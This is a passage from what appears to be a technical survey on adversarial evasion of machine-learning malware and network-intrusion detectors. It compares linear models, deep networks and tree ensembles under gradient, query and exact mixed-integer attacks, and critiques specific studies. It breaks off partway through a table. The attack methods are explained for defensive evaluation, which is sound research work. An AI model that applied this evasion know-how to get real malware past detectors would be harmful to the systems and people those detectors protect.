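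The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's took 15 changes to fall that far. Demontis and colleagues call this about a tenfold improvement, although these figures give 7.5. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

Sec-SVM detected only slightly less unaltered malware than the ordinary SVM. A third model averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half of the features. Averaging also evened out the weights, the largest of which was about 1. This model was easier to evade than Sec-SVM, but it had the best detection rate on unaltered apps, over 96%, so spreading the weight a little does not have to reduce accuracy.

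The attacker's job may have become harder than the count of 15 changes suggests. Against the ordinary SVM, the attack mostly added features, which is easy to do with code that never runs. Sec-SVM gave benign-looking features smaller weights than suspicious ones, so the attack switched to deleting features. This is harder because hiding a suspicious function call can break the app or introduce other calls that look just as suspicious.

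Pierazzi and colleagues later rebuilt Sec-SVM by clipping its weights during training, and their version lost some accuracy on unaltered apps. They attribute part of the loss to the defense and part to their training method, which converged less well than the standard SVM software. Their transplanted code evaded this hardened detector. A transplant can add many features at once, so limiting each weight does little to stop an attacker who can easily change dozens of features. Demontis and colleagues also found that many changes could defeat the defense. After enough changes, their disguised malware had almost the same features as benign apps, and no learning algorithm could have separated the two.

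### Few large changes or many small ones

Evenly spread weights help against an attacker who can change only a few features, but not against one who can change every feature a little. In the ten-feature example, lowering each feature by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights, which is 7ε for both detectors. At ε = 0.6, both scores fall from 7 to 2.8, and the app evades both detectors. The dual norms predict this difference between the two budgets.

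An Android app either has a permission or doesn't, so a limit on the number of changes suits Android features well. It suits flow features less well, because an attacker who adds padding and delays changes the duration, byte count and mean packet size together, and each can change by a small amount.

The two kinds of attack also require different training. To resist small changes to every feature, a linear model should have a small sum of absolute weights. Penalizing that sum tends to push many weights to exactly zero, so the model relies on a few features and is easy to evade by changing them. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity. They also cite a proof that the ordinary SVM's penalty on squared weights is equivalent to training the model to withstand noise of limited Euclidean length, which affects all features slightly. The ordinary SVM was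 therefore already robust in a sense, but an Android malware detector needs to resist changes to a few features instead.

### Regularization within one family of models

Regularization is any restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large weights. In their study of why attacks transfer, Demontis and colleagues tested its effect on linear and kernel SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method) and networks with two hidden layers. They trained each kind of model with weak and with strong regularization, then attacked both versions with full knowledge of the model. One task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the attacker's change to the image. The other was to detect Android malware to which the attacker could add up to 30 features.

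In every family, the strongly regularized version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under attack. The difference was statistically significant across ten repetitions. Too much regularization would harm accuracy on ordinary inputs, so Demontis and colleagues chose settings at which both versions did about equally well on them.

This is good evidence for making a given type of model simpler, but it does not show that simpler types of model are safer. In the digit experiment, nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones. A team also cannot use gradient size to rank different types of model by vulnerability, since the weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. Rescaling a model's scores changes its gradients but not its decisions, so gradient size is informative only relative to how far the scores lie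 from the threshold.

Simplicity also matters in the attacker's surrogate. Suppose an attacker follows the surrogate's gradient for a Euclidean distance ε. If the loss is nearly linear over that distance, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₂ · cos θ

where ∇ₓL is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. If the target's gradient has length 4 and ε is 0.5, an attacker with full knowledge raises the loss by 2. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.6 raises it by 1.2. The defender controls the gradient's length through regularization, while the attacker tries to find a surrogate whose gradient points the same way.

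Strongly regularized surrogates produced attacks that transferred better on average. A complex model's loss can change a lot when someone retrains it on a different sample of the same data, so an attack may reach a peak in the loss that exists only in that surrogate. A smoother model has fewer such peaks. In the digit experiment, simple surrogates trained on a fifth of the available surrogate data worked almost as well as those trained on all of it.

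An attacker doesn't need to build a deep network to fool one. A team that keeps a complex model secret should include a strongly regularized linear surrogate in its transfer tests, since it may well be the most effective surrogate and takes the least compute to train.

### Adding layers to a flow detector

Depth adds a different kind of complexity than weak regularization does. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained five neural networks to find malicious flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of traffic from simulated company networks. Each neural network took 78 features as input, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The attack, the fast gradient sign method, changed each feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. The table gives the share of malicious flows that each neural network still detected.

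| Units in each hidden layer | No attack | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.700 |
| 64, 128 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.533 |
| 64, 128, 128 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.431 | 0.285 |
| 64, 128, 512, 128 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.539 | 0.325 |
| 64, 128, 512, 128, 64 | 0.999 | 0.592 | 0.246 | 0.000 |

Without an attack, the five networks performed almost the same. Under an attack with ε = 0.1, the network with one hidden layer still caught 70% of the malicious flows, while the network with five hidden layers caught none.

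Depth mattered much less when elShehaby and Matrawy used the same designs on MNIST's handwritten digits. At ε = 0.1, accuracy was 35.3% with one hidden layer, 50.1% with four and 45.1% with five, so the deeper networks did somewhat better. They suggest that an image's 784 pixels give an attacker many values to change, even against a shallow network, whereas a flow detector's 78 features do not, so depth matters more for the flow detector.

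That is plausible, but the digit networks are a poor basis for comparison. They misclassified between 9% and 13% of unaltered digits, while the lightly penalized linear model of Szegedy and colleagues misclassified only 7.4%, so something probably went wrong in training the networks.

The flow results are also hard to interpret because the networks differ in width as well as depth. The smallest has about 5,000 parameters and the largest about 153,000. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The network with four hidden layers has almost five times as many parameters as the one with three, yet it held up slightly better at the two largest budgets. The fifth layer adds only 64 units, and detection at ε = 0.1 drops from 32.5% to zero. Some of this may be luck, because there is only one figure per network and no measure of how much retraining would change it.

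The test also used a single gradient step and altered only feature vectors. elShehaby and Matrawy defend the second choice by pointing out that every attack on real traffic ultimately changes the features. But a real attack may change a few features by much more than ε = 0.1 allows.

### A shallow network against adversarially trained deep ones

In 2026 elShehaby and Matrawy followed this up by testing about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the same dataset. They used the same five network designs, with 12 to 123 input features, one of three activation functions (the nonlinear function each unit applies), and either dropout or no dropout. They also added the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent to the attacks.

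On average, the attack success rate rose with each added layer for all three attacks and all three activation functions. Using more features generally made the networks easier to fool, but networks with 12 features were easier to fool than those with 30 at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that with so few features, each carries so much weight that even a small change matters. This resembles the uneven linear model. Dropout made little difference.

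elShehaby and Matrawy compared their preferred design, one hidden layer with 30 features and ReLU units, with adversarially trained networks that had four and five hidden layers and used all 123 features. At ε = 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the small network. Success rates were above 50% and 60% against the deep ReLU networks, and close to 100% against deep networks with the other two activation functions. They conclude that a simple architecture protects better than adversarial training and requires fewer resources.

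The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the small network also had far fewer inputs. At the same ε, an attacker can make about four times as much total change with 123 features as with 30. If gradients grow with the square root of the number of inputs, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found for images, that difference alone would make the deep networks about twice as sensitive. elShehaby and Matrawy's own results show that extra features increase vulnerability. A fair test would give the deep networks the same 30 features and also apply adversarial training to the shallow network, which might then perform best. The adversarial training budget would also be useful to know, since a network trained against small changes may not resist changes as large as ε = 0.5.

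It is also doubtful whether ReLU's advantage offers real protection. A ReLU unit's derivative is zero whenever its input is negative, and elShehaby and Matrawy argue that this disrupts the attack's gradients, an effect they call gradient masking and treat as a defense. If they are right, an attacker who doesn't use gradients could still find flows that evade the network. But gradient attacks work well on ordinary ReLU networks for images, so their explanation needs testing.

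All three of their attacks use the target's own gradients, so none can show whether the ReLU network's low attack success rate comes from robustness or gradient masking. They had also trained shallow networks with the other two activation functions, so they could easily have tested the ReLU version on the flows that fooled those networks. If many of those flows also evaded the ReLU version, the low success rate would owe more to masking than to robustness.

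The trend with depth also appeared with the other activation functions, so masking in ReLU units can't explain all of it. This is the study's best evidence for keeping flow detectors shallow, but it comes from one dataset and from networks whose width changed along with their depth.

### Did the deep networks make confident mistakes?

elShehaby and Matrawy also measured how far each attack lowered the probability that a network gave to the correct class. The median drop was large for the shallowest network and very small for the deepest. They interpret this as a dangerous failure, in which deep networks give wrong answers with high confidence while shallow ones become unsure but keep the right answer.

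This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the definition. Suppose a network gives a malicious flow a 99% probability of being malicious, and an attack lowers that probability to 5%. The network now confidently calls the flow benign, and the probability of the correct class has dropped by 94 percentage points. Confident mistakes should therefore produce large drops, not small ones.

Both measurements could be correct if the attacks, averaged over all budgets, fooled the deepest network less than half of the time and barely changed its output when they failed. The median would then describe failed attacks and not measure how confident the network was when it was wrong. The small change in output could also be a sign of gradient masking, in which case the attack results would understate how vulnerable the deep networks were. Checking this would require analyzing the successful attacks separately.

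### Malware detectors that gained from depth

Stokes, Wang and colleagues found the opposite effect in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017). Their data came from an antimalware engine that ran 2.37 million Windows files in an emulator and recorded their behavior. From these records they selected 50,000 yes-or-no features, such as the presence of a particular text string or sequence of three system calls, and used random projection to compress them into 4,000 inputs. Their networks had one to four hidden layers of 2,000 units each.

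The attacker knew the whole model and changed one feature at a time, for up to 20 steps. At each step, the attacker used the gradient either to switch off the feature that looked most malicious or to switch on the one that looked most benign. The network with one hidden layer was the easiest to evade, and resistance increased with every added layer.

This test of depth is better controlled than the flow experiments and uses far more data. It also uses a different attack, which makes a few large changes to yes-or-no features instead of small changes to every feature. A deep network might be better at combining many weak signs of malice, so switching off a few would matter less. Stokes and colleagues did not test this explanation.

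Their result needs the same check for gradient masking as the flow results, because the attack ranked features by the gradient of the network's final probabilities. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken for images, appeared to work well against this attack. That suggests the attack was too weak to expose distillation's flaw, so the deeper networks may also be less resistant than they appeared. The attack also edited feature vectors, which is realistic only if a malware author could rewrite the program to match.

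Stokes and colleagues also regularized their networks with weight decay and found that it offered little defense. The weakest of the four penalties they tried gave the best overall resistance. This contradicts the finding that stronger regularization helped within each family of models. A possible reason is that a penalty shrinks the gradients but also pulls the scores of malicious files closer to the threshold. If the gradients and the distance to the threshold both shrink by half, the attacker needs as many changes as before.

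Together, these experiments don't support a general rule about depth. A team could test the effect of depth on its own data by training networks with one to five hidden layers of equal width on the same features, several times each, and setting them all to the same false-positive rate. The attacks used to test these networks should include a search that doesn't use gradients. None of the studies of depth described here did all of this.

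### When attackers change files blindly

Two detectors may rank differently when the attacker has no access to gradients. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) compared MalConv, the convolutional network that reads raw bytes, with a simpler model that looks for a million short byte sequences (n-grams). Both were trained on the same set of about two million files. The simulated attackers knew nothing about how either model worked, although in one test they could query the n-gram model.

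The first test applied up to ten random changes, such as renaming a section or adding an unused function, to each of 1,000 malicious programs. Only three files evaded the n-gram model and 20 evaded MalConv. Four commercial antivirus products, tested the same way, missed between 130 and 783 files. The second test queried the n-gram model to find an important region of up to 2,048 bytes, then overwrote it, sometimes with content from benign programs. Neither model's accuracy changed much.

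Packing, which compresses a program so that most of its original bytes no longer appear, hurt MalConv more than the n-gram model. It lowered MalConv's detection rate from 97.2% to 92.2% and the n-gram model's from 98.7% to 95.0%. False-positive rates rose sharply, to 31.9% for MalConv and 25.2% for the n-gram model, probably because most of the packed files in the training data were malicious.

In the last test, a tool hid malicious code inside benign programs by reusing instructions that the programs already contained. MalConv flagged 18.8% of the infected files and the n-gram model 15.3%, but both had wrongly flagged most of these programs before the infection. Files flagged only after infection accounted for just 1.2 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively, so both models missed nearly all of the infections.

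The simpler model did better in two of these tests, about as well in the third and very slightly worse in the last. But the models flagged 7.9% and 9.3% of benign files before any attack, which is far too many for a real antivirus product. Fleshman and colleagues note that the few files that evaded the models had started close to the threshold. A stricter threshold would put more malicious files close to it, so blind changes would probably evade detection more often.

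Only 2% of the malicious files evaded MalConv after random changes, but 60% of samples did in a gradient attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues, who appended 10,000 optimized bytes to malware and tested a MalConv they had trained themselves. The two experiments used different data and thresholds, but the gap between their results is much larger than the gap between MalConv and the n-gram model. For a team that expects only random changes, the choice between MalConv and the n-gram model may matter less than keeping false positives down.

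### The accuracy cost that benchmarks can hide

The simple models above seem almost as accurate as complex ones, which would make them an easy choice if they were also harder to evade. The difference in accuracy may be small partly because the test data are too easy. *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?* (Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) compared simple and complex models on eleven malware datasets. The simple models were One-Rule, which looks at a single feature and predicts the label that usually goes with its value, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers. Scores reached above 99%, and the gap between simple and complex models was only 5.6 percentage points.

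Bettaieb and colleagues found that a few features dominated the classification, apparently because some features vary too little in academic datasets. They do not conclude that simple models are better, and such a benchmark cannot show what a complex model would add on harder data. A model that would be very easy to evade can also score well on it, as One-Rule does, even though an attacker has to change only the one feature it uses. Even the gap of 5.6 points may be important in practice, since it would amount to 56 more missed files in every thousand if it consisted entirely of missed malware.

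Results on Android are less clear. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (2025) compares deep models from earlier research with traditional models that the original researchers had left out. The deep models did better in only some cases, so a team can't assume that a deep model will be more accurate than a well-tuned traditional one.

Summary scores can also make a large difference in false alarms look small. In elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 study, the networks with 30 features had F1 scores (an average of precision and detection rate) of 0.9950 with one hidden layer and 0.9998 with five. But precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 99.10% for the shallow network and 99.98% for the deep one. Out of 10,000 alarms, 90 would be false for the shallow network and two for the deep one. Judging by the reported figures, about 6% of the test flows were malicious, so the networks would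 raise roughly 600 and 10 false alarms per million benign flows, a difference that a company recording millions of flows a day would notice.

Stokes and colleagues also found that deeper networks performed better at very low false-positive rates. With the threshold at a probability of 0.5, their network with one hidden layer had the lowest error rate, 1.14%, compared with 1.16% to 1.21% for the deeper ones. But the researchers wanted to flag no more than 0.01% of benign files, because a false alarm can delete a file that the operating system needs. The shallow network couldn't meet this limit, since its false-positive rate jumped straight to more than 0.015%.

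Testing on newer data helps reveal such drawbacks, but it doesn't measure resistance to evasion. In *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations*, Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues compared tables of program features with graphs of how a program's parts call each other, which they gave to neural networks. The tables generally led to better detection, and those built without running the files continued to work well on packed programs and on files from new sources. However, simple attacks that altered the files still got past detectors using these tables.

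A team can check its benchmark by training a One-Rule model, which classifies inputs using a single feature, on it. If that model separates nearly all the malicious inputs from the benign ones, the benchmark won't show how much accuracy a simpler detector loses. The team then needs harder test data, such as recent malware and unusual benign files, to decide whether the simpler detector is accurate enough.

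## Judging tree ensembles

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are common in tools that detect malware, phishing and online fraud, according to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Gradient attacks can't run directly on these models, and in the Windows malware comparison, attacks transferred from neural networks had no effect on boosted trees. Tree ensembles therefore look like a good choice against gradient-based evasion. Two studies from 2026 tested this on network flows and reached opposite conclusions.

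### A score that moves in steps

Each test in a tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds or averages the numbers from its trees to get a score, so the score changes only when some feature crosses a threshold.

Here is a made-up flow detector with two trees, which flags any flow that scores zero or more:

- Tree 1 gives −3 if the mean packet size is at least 500 bytes and the flow lasts at least 20 seconds. Otherwise it gives +2.
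- Tree 2 gives +1 if the flow has more than 100 packets and −1 if it doesn't.

A malicious flow with 150 packets, a mean packet size of 490 bytes and a duration of 19 seconds scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the detector flags it. The model inherently masks its gradient, which is zero for all three features, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the flow unchanged. But if the attacker adds 10 bytes to each packet and one second to the duration, the score falls to −3 + 1 = −2 and the flow passes.

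A gradient-free search can fail here too. If it changes one feature at a time and keeps only changes that lower the score, it will cut the number of packets, which brings the score down to 1, and then stall. Larger packets and a longer duration lower the score further only when combined.

### Evasion as an optimization problem

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found a way to search every combination of changes. They look for the input x′ closest to the original x that gets a different label:

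minimize d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

Here c is the classifier's label and d is the distance the attacker wants to keep small. A feature can take infinitely many values, but the score depends only on which side of each threshold the value falls on. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs.

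For the toy detector, let s, t and n be 1 if the flow passes the tests for packet size, duration and number of packets, and 0 if it doesn't. Tree 1 has a leaf a₁ for small packets, a₂ for large packets in a short flow and a₃ for large packets in a long flow. Tree 2 has leaves b₁ and b₂. Each leaf variable is 1 if the flow ends up there. The constraints are:

- Each tree uses exactly one leaf: a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ = 1.
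- The leaves agree with the tests: a₂ + a₃ = s, a₃ ≤ t ≤ 1 − a₂ and b₁ = n.
- The flow evades the detector: 2a₁ + 2a₂ − 3a₃ + b₁ − b₂ < 0.

The original flow has s = 0, t = 0 and n = 1, so the number of changed features is s + t + (1 − n). The smallest value that satisfies the constraints is 2, achieved by making the packets larger and the duration longer. The program can instead minimize the size of the changes, measuring each feature's change as the distance to the nearest threshold it has to cross. Further constraints keep tests on the same feature consistent (a flow can't last both under 20 seconds and over 60) and can express simple facts about real inputs, such as that a flow uses only one protocol.

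The solver either finds the nearest evading input or proves that none exists within the limits. If it finishes, it can therefore give the exact robust detection rate for the files tested, not just an upper bound.

An exact search for an input that a tree ensemble gives a particular label may not finish in a practical amount of time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof starts from the standard logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies m clauses, each of which joins three (possibly negated) variables with "or". They build one tree per clause, which gives +1 if the clause holds and −m if it fails. A single failure makes the total at most (m − 1) − m = −1, so the total is positive only if every clause holds. A search that was fast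 for all tree ensembles would therefore solve all such logic problems quickly.

Ordinary ensembles are often easier to search exactly than the worst case, although Chen and colleagues report that a single search can take up to an hour. A team might run the exact search on a few hundred files and use a faster attack on the rest. Kantchelian and colleagues describe a faster attack that repeatedly finds the single feature change that moves the score most. Each round goes through every tree once and skips branches that would require a second change, but the attack can stall in the same way as the search on the toy detector.

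### Accurate and brittle on digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used both searches to compare seven classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The test error rates were 0.25% for the boosted trees and 0.20% for the random forest, about the same as for a network with three hidden layers and far below the 1.5% for two linear models. The researchers then took 100 digits that every model had classified correctly and measured how much they had to alter each one to change its label. They measured the alteration in four ways: the number of changed pixels, the total change, its Euclidean length and the largest change to any pixel. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool by all four measures.

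The comparison favors the deep network and the kernel SVM, which faced only approximate attacks. Those attacks may have missed smaller changes, so both models could be more fragile than they appear. The exact search covered the trees, the linear models and a shallow maxout network, so it is safe to conclude that on these digits the trees were easier to fool than the linear models, which are simpler and less accurate.

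Chen and colleagues later measured how small the changes were on the same task. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.061 for boosted trees (about 16 of the 255 steps between black and white) and 0.041 for a random forest (about 10 steps).

Much of this comes from how trees learn. Ordinary training chooses whichever threshold best separates the classes, even if many training examples lie just beside it. Chen and colleagues instead find the examples that an attacker could push across each candidate threshold, and score the threshold as if those examples had gone to whichever side does more harm. On the digit data, with an allowed shift of 0.3, this raised the average distance to 0.332 for boosted trees and 0.266 for the forest. The boosted trees' accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.6%, and the forest's stayed the same. This result shows that a model built from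 thresholds needn't be brittle. The method did less well on a set of genetic sequences, where the distance for boosted trees only doubled and their accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.6%.

Kantchelian and colleagues tried a different remedy, adversarial boosting. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training digit to fool the trees built so far, and added the altered digits to the training data. After 1,000 rounds, the model misread slightly fewer ordinary digits than the original boosted trees did, and it withstood changes to a few pixels better than any other model in the comparison. But it was easier to fool than the original trees when changes were measured by the other three distances. Spreading a linear model's weights evenly has a similar drawback. A team that hardens a tree ensemble should test it under more than one distance.

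### Two studies of flow detectors

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that a random forest collapsed under attack. They trained the forest and two neural networks to sort network flows into benign traffic and 11 kinds of attack, using ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows from an emulated smart home. The first network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is designed for sequences. The second, which they call convolutional, consists of six fully connected layers by their own description. Because the forest has no gradient, they attacked it with flows they had altered to fool the second network.

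| Accuracy | "Convolutional" network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| One step, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| 40 steps, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| One step, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| 40 steps, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues blame the forest's thresholds, which they say attackers can easily exploit, and recommend the "convolutional" network for use in practice.

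Zaro (2026) found the reverse in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. Zaro trained a random forest, boosted trees (using the XGBoost package), a small convolutional network and a small transformer to separate malicious from benign flows in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, another public dataset. All four had a false-positive rate of about 1%. Zaro then applied the exact search of Kantchelian and colleagues to up to 200 flows from each attack family in each of five repetitions.

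At ε = 0.2, the search certified that at least 99.8% of malicious flows could not evade the forest, and 100.0% (after rounding) could not evade the boosted trees. At ε = 0.5, the certified rates were 98.8% for the forest and 99.3% for the boosted trees. The neural networks did reasonably well up to ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.5, projected gradient descent with full access to the model cut the convolutional network's detection rate to 22.0% and the transformer's to 82.4%.

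Two details in Zaro's figures need care. A separate search designed for trees left only 99.7% of flows detected by XGBoost at ε = 0.2, which is impossible if 100.0% of the same flows are certified under the same limits. The two tests must have differed in their flows or in the changes they allowed, though the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion. The other detail concerns the networks. A query attack, which had less information, reduced the convolutional network's detection rate to 18.7% and the transformer's to 66.7%. Both rates are lower than under the white-box attack, which was therefore probably too weak. (The query attack also used a different mix of flows, which may explain part of the gap.)

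### What could account for the difference

The two studies differ in almost every choice that matters:

| | Raj and colleagues | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 30, including flow ID, ports and timestamp | 82, without these |
| Inputs the attack may change | All 30 | 42 |
| Scaling | Raw values, standardized | Logarithms, standardized |
| Attacks on trees | Transfer from a neural network | Transfer, queries, a search for trees, exact search |
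| What the figure measures | Correct labels among 12 classes | Malicious flows detected at about 1% false positives |

Zaro's trees did better despite facing the stronger attacks, so attack strength can't explain the difference. Zaro also used transferred attacks, and even at ε = 0.5 both tree ensembles caught about 99.9% of the altered flows.

The inputs are the most likely cause, although neither study tested this. Raj and colleagues' forest used each flow's timestamp as an input. *ACI-IoT-2023*, the paper that introduced their dataset, describes five days of data collection, and the Army Cyber Institute's *ACI IoT Network Traffic Dataset 2023* comes with timesheets for the attacks. If each attack ran in its own period, a forest could label flows almost perfectly by learning when each period began and ended. Because Raj and colleagues split the flows at random, the test flows came from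 the same periods as the training flows.

Very small perturbations could change such a forest's predictions. If the traffic was spread evenly over five days, the timestamps have a standard deviation of about 35 hours, so a shift of ε = 0.01 moves a flow by about 20 minutes, which could take it out of a short attack period. The fast gradient sign method would shift the timestamp by the full ε even if the network that supplied the gradient barely used the timestamp. A 20-minute shift would hardly change the score of a network whose output varies smoothly with time.

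This would explain why the altered flows did more damage to the forest than to the network they were meant to fool, when transferred attacks usually do less damage to the new model than to the original one. At ε = 0.01, they lowered the network's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and the forest's by 73. It would also explain why larger changes did the forest no further harm, since changing a flow more would make no difference once it was outside its period.

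Flow IDs and ports could have the same effect. Raj and colleagues converted each flow ID to an arbitrary whole number, so adding 0.01 standard deviations to one turns it into a different ID. *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation* (2024) shows how similar fields leak labels. In its data, the source port stayed the same throughout a session and packet ID numbers increased one by one, so a model trained on part of a session could recognize the rest without learning anything about the attack. Zaro removed flow IDs, addresses, ports and timestamps for this reason.

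If this explanation is right, the forest had a problem before anyone attacked it, because later traffic would fall outside every period it had learned. Raj and colleagues could check by training the forest without these fields, or by shifting only the timestamp. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) sets up a similar comparison on other data, with separate models for behavioral features alone, behavioral features plus timestamps, and larger feature sets with and without host addresses. Adding random noise would also help, because if the forest fails under noise, its failure doesn't depend on the attack's direction. Raj and colleagues describe such a test and say the "convolutional" network performed best, but they give no figures.

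Judging from Raj and colleagues' summary figures, the forest may have stopped detecting attacks almost completely. Benign flows made up 26.9% of the test data, so a forest that called every flow benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score of 11.4%. The forest's accuracy under attack was almost exactly the same, and its reported F1 score was 11.6%. However, Raj and colleagues write that it also failed to classify benign traffic correctly, which doesn't fit this explanation, and the match may be a coincidence.

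The same ε can represent very different changes depending on how features are scaled. Suppose flow durations have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, mostly because of a few long connections. On Raj and colleagues' scale, ε = 0.01 would be 0.3 seconds, enough to make a 0.1-second flow four times as long. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, ε = 0.01 would change a typical feature by about 3%, ε = 0.2 would roughly double it, and ε = 0.5 would multiply it by five. A 20-fold difference in ε therefore does not mean that Zaro's trees withstood changes 20 times as large as those that defeated Raj and colleagues' forest.

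Zaro had not expected the trees to do so well, and suggests that many of their splits use features the attacker could not change, such as the server's replies and the flags in packet headers. This is plausible but unverified. Zaro could test it by allowing changes to all 82 features, or by training trees on only the 42 the attacker controls. The restriction on which features could change can't fully explain the trees' performance, since it applied equally to the convolutional network, which failed at ε = 0.5.

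If Zaro is right, the certified rates depend heavily on who controls the other end of the connection. When malware sends stolen files to the attacker's own server, the attacker can also pad the server's replies, and the certificates don't cover that. The certificates also apply to feature vectors, and most of the vectors in the main experiment broke some arithmetic rule, such as the rule that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. When Zaro repeated the gradient and query attacks with eight such rules enforced, the tree ensembles still detected 99.8% of the malicious flows at budgets up to ε = 0.2.

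Zaro's result is the better evidence about trees that use only a flow's behavior as input, because it comes from an exact search and the query attack gave similar results on a second dataset. Raj and colleagues' result is a good reason to check a forest's inputs before trusting its accuracy, but it doesn't show that thresholds are the problem, since Zaro's trees use them too.

### Attacks missing from the training data

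Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as a stand-in for new ones. Removing whole families of attacks from the training data was meant only to confirm that the stand-in worked, but it showed that the stand-in didn't work. The table gives the detection rate for each family when the model had trained on benign traffic and the other five families. The last row gives the lowest detection rate in any of Zaro's attacks on known families with budgets up to ε = 0.2, excluding the exact search.

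| Family missing from training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
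| Average of the six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| *Known attacks, altered* | *99.7%* | *99.7%* | *90.9%* | *94.6%* |

An altered flow stays close to the original attack, while a new kind of attack may look nothing like those in the training data. Distributed denial of service, the only family that every model caught, probably resembles the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that remained in training. Each repetition tested only 221 botnet flows and 32 web flows, so the figures for those two families are very uncertain.

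Both tree ensembles were more robust to altered attacks than both networks, and better at detecting new attack families. Robustness was otherwise no guide to how well a model detected new families. The two ensembles were equally robust, but XGBoost caught only about half as many new attacks as the forest. The forest's detection of port scans varied widely with which flows were in the training sample, from over 80% in two repetitions to about a quarter in the other three.

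A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss most new attacks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. For new families, XGBoost's average AUROC was 0.966, but it detected only 40.2% of the flows. The missed flows generally scored higher than most benign traffic but below the highest-scoring 1% of it, where the alarm threshold was set.

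Zaro tried two detectors that learn only from benign traffic, and they caught 10.5% and 4.6% of new attacks at the same false-positive rate. Retraining the tree ensembles to classify attacks by family, and to flag flows they couldn't confidently classify as benign, raised XGBoost's average to 52.7% and lowered the forest's to 67.0%.

On the second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the forest caught 83.3% of new attacks, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%, while all three caught over 96% of altered versions of known attacks. The size of the gap depends on the data, so a team would have to measure it on its own traffic, which takes one extra training run for each family of attacks.

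## Choosing features and limiting how the score may move

If Zaro's tree ensembles resisted evasion because many of their splits used features the attacker couldn't change, the choice of features may matter as much as the choice of model. A feature helps detection when its values differ between malicious and benign inputs, but many such features also help the attacker because the attacker can change them.

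Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, measured both effects on Windows programs. They trained the same models on EMBER's large feature set and on 40 features picked by hand, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They picked features that an attacker without the malware's source code would find hard to change in a direction that helps evade detection. They then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each model had detected.

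With the 40 features, a random forest had an AUROC of 94.6%, and three of the 200 programs evaded it. With the EMBER features, its AUROC rose to 96.2%, but 38 programs evaded it. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a file by the training files most similar to it, gained about five points of AUROC from the EMBER features, but the number of programs that evaded it rose from 13 to all 200. elShehaby and Matrawy's flow networks also tended to become easier to fool as they gained features. The number of features is only part of the problem, though, because an attacker can't exploit a feature they can't change.

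### Sorting features by what the attacker can change

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, sort yes-or-no features by which changes an attacker can make cheaply without risking the malware's function. There are four possibilities:

| What the attacker can easily do | Example | What to do with the feature |
|---|---|---|
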